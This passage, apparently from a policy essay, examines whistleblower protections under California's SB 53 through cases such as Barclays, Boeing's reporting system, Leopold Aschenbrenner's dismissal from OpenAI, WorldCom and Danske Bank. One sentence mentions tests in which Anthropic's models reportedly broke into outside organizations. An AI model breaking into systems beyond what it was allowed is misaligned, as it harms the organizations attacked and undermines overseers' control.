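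An employee told the board about the search in early 2017. In May 2018 the UK's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Staley £642,430 and required Barclays to report to them every year on how it handled whistleblowers. Staley kept his job. That December, New York's banking regulator fined the bank $15 million over the same events.

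None of SB 53's four channel duties would have prevented Staley's search for the anonymous reporter. UK regulators could fine him without a specific ban on tracing because UK financial regulation imposes a general duty on individual bankers to act with due skill, care and diligence. Executives of AI developers in California have no equivalent regulator. If one of them ordered a similar search, an employee would have to discover it and then persuade a court that it broke the promise of anonymity.

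The annual reporting requirement would be easier for California to copy. A developer could tell the Attorney General each year how many reports it received and whether anyone tried to identify the people who made them, without disclosing the content of any report.

### Boeing's reporting system

The Delaware litigation against Boeing's directors concerned what information reached the board before and after two 737 MAX crashes. After those crashes, Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to convene an expert panel, which examined whether employees could raise concerns. In February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems ensured open communication and protection from retaliation.

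The panel focused particularly on Boeing engineers who check aircraft on the regulator's behalf. Boeing had reorganized their management to make interference harder. The panel considered this an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide who loses work first in a downturn.

SB 53's ban on retaliation would cover a lower performance ranking, but an employee would struggle to prove that her report was the reason for it. AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, so a manager could also punish her by recommending a smaller grant, without mentioning the report. A company could guard against this by having someone outside her team compare her pay and ratings with her colleagues' a year after she reports. That would work only if she had given her name or the company reviewed everyone on the team.

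### Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board

The best-known dispute over an internal warning at an AI developer concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi summarizes the account Aschenbrenner gave in a 2024 podcast interview and warns that it is only one side.

By that account, Aschenbrenner argued in a memo that OpenAI was not protecting its model weights and research secrets well enough against espionage, especially by China. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with the board. Human resources then gave him a formal warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Later, staff questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company, and went through his communications.

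OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking information. The alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing what he considered confidential. He says the company told him that the security memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. He also says it offered him equity worth nearly $1 million if he signed its exit papers, and that he refused.

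In July 2024 OpenAI told *The New York Times* that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". It also objected to his description of the security incident, which it said it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. Aschenbrenner places the incident after his memo, so the accounts conflict on timing unless they refer to different incidents. Without OpenAI's personnel records, outsiders cannot tell whether it would have dismissed him over the planning document alone.

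Aschenbrenner's alleged offense was telling the board about his concerns. Under SB 53, the company itself would have had to give his report to the directors if he had been a covered employee and had used the internal channel to report a breach of the company's own security commitments.

The second change concerns proof. If he could have established that somebody made the remark he describes, it would have been strong evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway.

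Anonymity would have done little for him, since people inside the company already knew he had written the memo. The ban on retaliation also may not cover a report made straight to a director. Section 1107.1(a) protects a report to a person with authority over the employee. A court would probably accept that a company's board has authority over all its employees, but it is less clear that one director acting alone does.

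### Resignations, incidents and lawsuits since then

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly accused both it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that within days members of both parties in Congress called for new rules. The article does not report whether Coxon had first raised his concerns inside Anthropic, so his departure is not evidence that the company's channel failed.

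He might have found the channel poorly suited to his concern. The belief that two companies are developing AI too quickly is a criticism of their whole strategy, and directors who receive it will usually already know that strategy. A formal report would need a narrower claim, such as that a particular model's safeguards had failed.

It remains unclear whether any employee gave an internal warning before the summer's incidents at OpenAI, or before those in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organizations during tests. If the California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI reaches discovery, it could provide the first detailed record of how a frontier developer handled a safety report.

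In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company for retaliation in federal court in California. He alleges that it dismissed him days after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance. The company does not appear to be a frontier developer, so SB 53 would not have given him a reporting channel, but his case illustrates the usual dispute over whether an employee was dismissed for reporting a concern or for poor work.

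### How companies absorb reports

A report is easily lost when whoever receives it accepts an explanation from the people it questions. In 2000 WorldCom staff in Britain told the local office of Arthur Andersen, then the company's outside auditor, that US finance managers had ordered them to release $33.6 million set aside for future bills. The British auditors told their American colleagues. Beresford and colleagues found that the Americans apparently accepted senior management's explanation and took the matter no further. A compliance officer at an AI developer would make the same mistake by asking the head of product whether a missing test mattered and copying the reply into the monthly update.

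When a company reclassifies a report as a personnel matter, the change can be hard for the reporter to notice. At Wells Fargo, human resources and the legal department treated each fake account as one employee's misconduct, and nobody combined the cases. By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI treated a memo about security as a problem with his behavior. An evaluator can make reclassification harder by stating at the top of her report that she is using the process in section 1107.1(e) and naming the danger or the part of the framework that the company broke.

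Some executives agree with a warning and then change little. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers of the 2024 open letter, said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company should put more effort into safety. He said Altman claimed to agree, but little changed, and Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. A conversation like this leaves no record for directors to read. A company that receives a written report at least has to state what it has done, even if it has done nothing.

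Delay is sometimes justified. On 13 June, Bobbitt decided not to go to the full WorldCom committee yet, and he and Malone used the next week to interview the two executives and get legal advice, so the delay produced evidence. Danske's auditors confirmed problems in 2014, but the bank took two more years to finish removing the customers. A reporter who receives a second update with no new step and no date for the next one has good reason to suspect a delay like Danske's.

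A reporter can be identified years after making a report. Wilkinson had left Danske more than four years before an Estonian newspaper named him on 26 September 2018. His lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2018), wrote to prosecutors and justice ministers in Estonia and Denmark the same day under the heading "Retaliation". One of the lawyers, Stephen Kohn, has also claimed that the bank made Wilkinson sign a restrictive agreement, according to Whistleblower Network News' *A Whistleblower Exposed Money Laundering at Danske Bank's Estonian Branch*. Because SB 53 has no confidentiality rule for internal reports, a California developer's own policy has to cover who may see a reporter's name, including after the reporter leaves.

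Cooper's warning succeeded mainly because she could prove it and because the person she called did not depend on the man she accused. The 2004 report at Wells Fargo also had good evidence, but it went only to managers. Cooper's timing also helped. WorldCom's chief executive had resigned in April, and KPMG had replaced the old auditor in May, so KPMG's Malone had no earlier approval of the accounts to defend. On 20 June Sullivan put his case to the committee in person, and some of the non-accountants in the room found it reasonable, but Malone insisted that it was wrong.

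A safety committee at an AI developer would need somebody in Malone's role, such as an outside evaluator who had not approved the release and could examine the model and test records directly.
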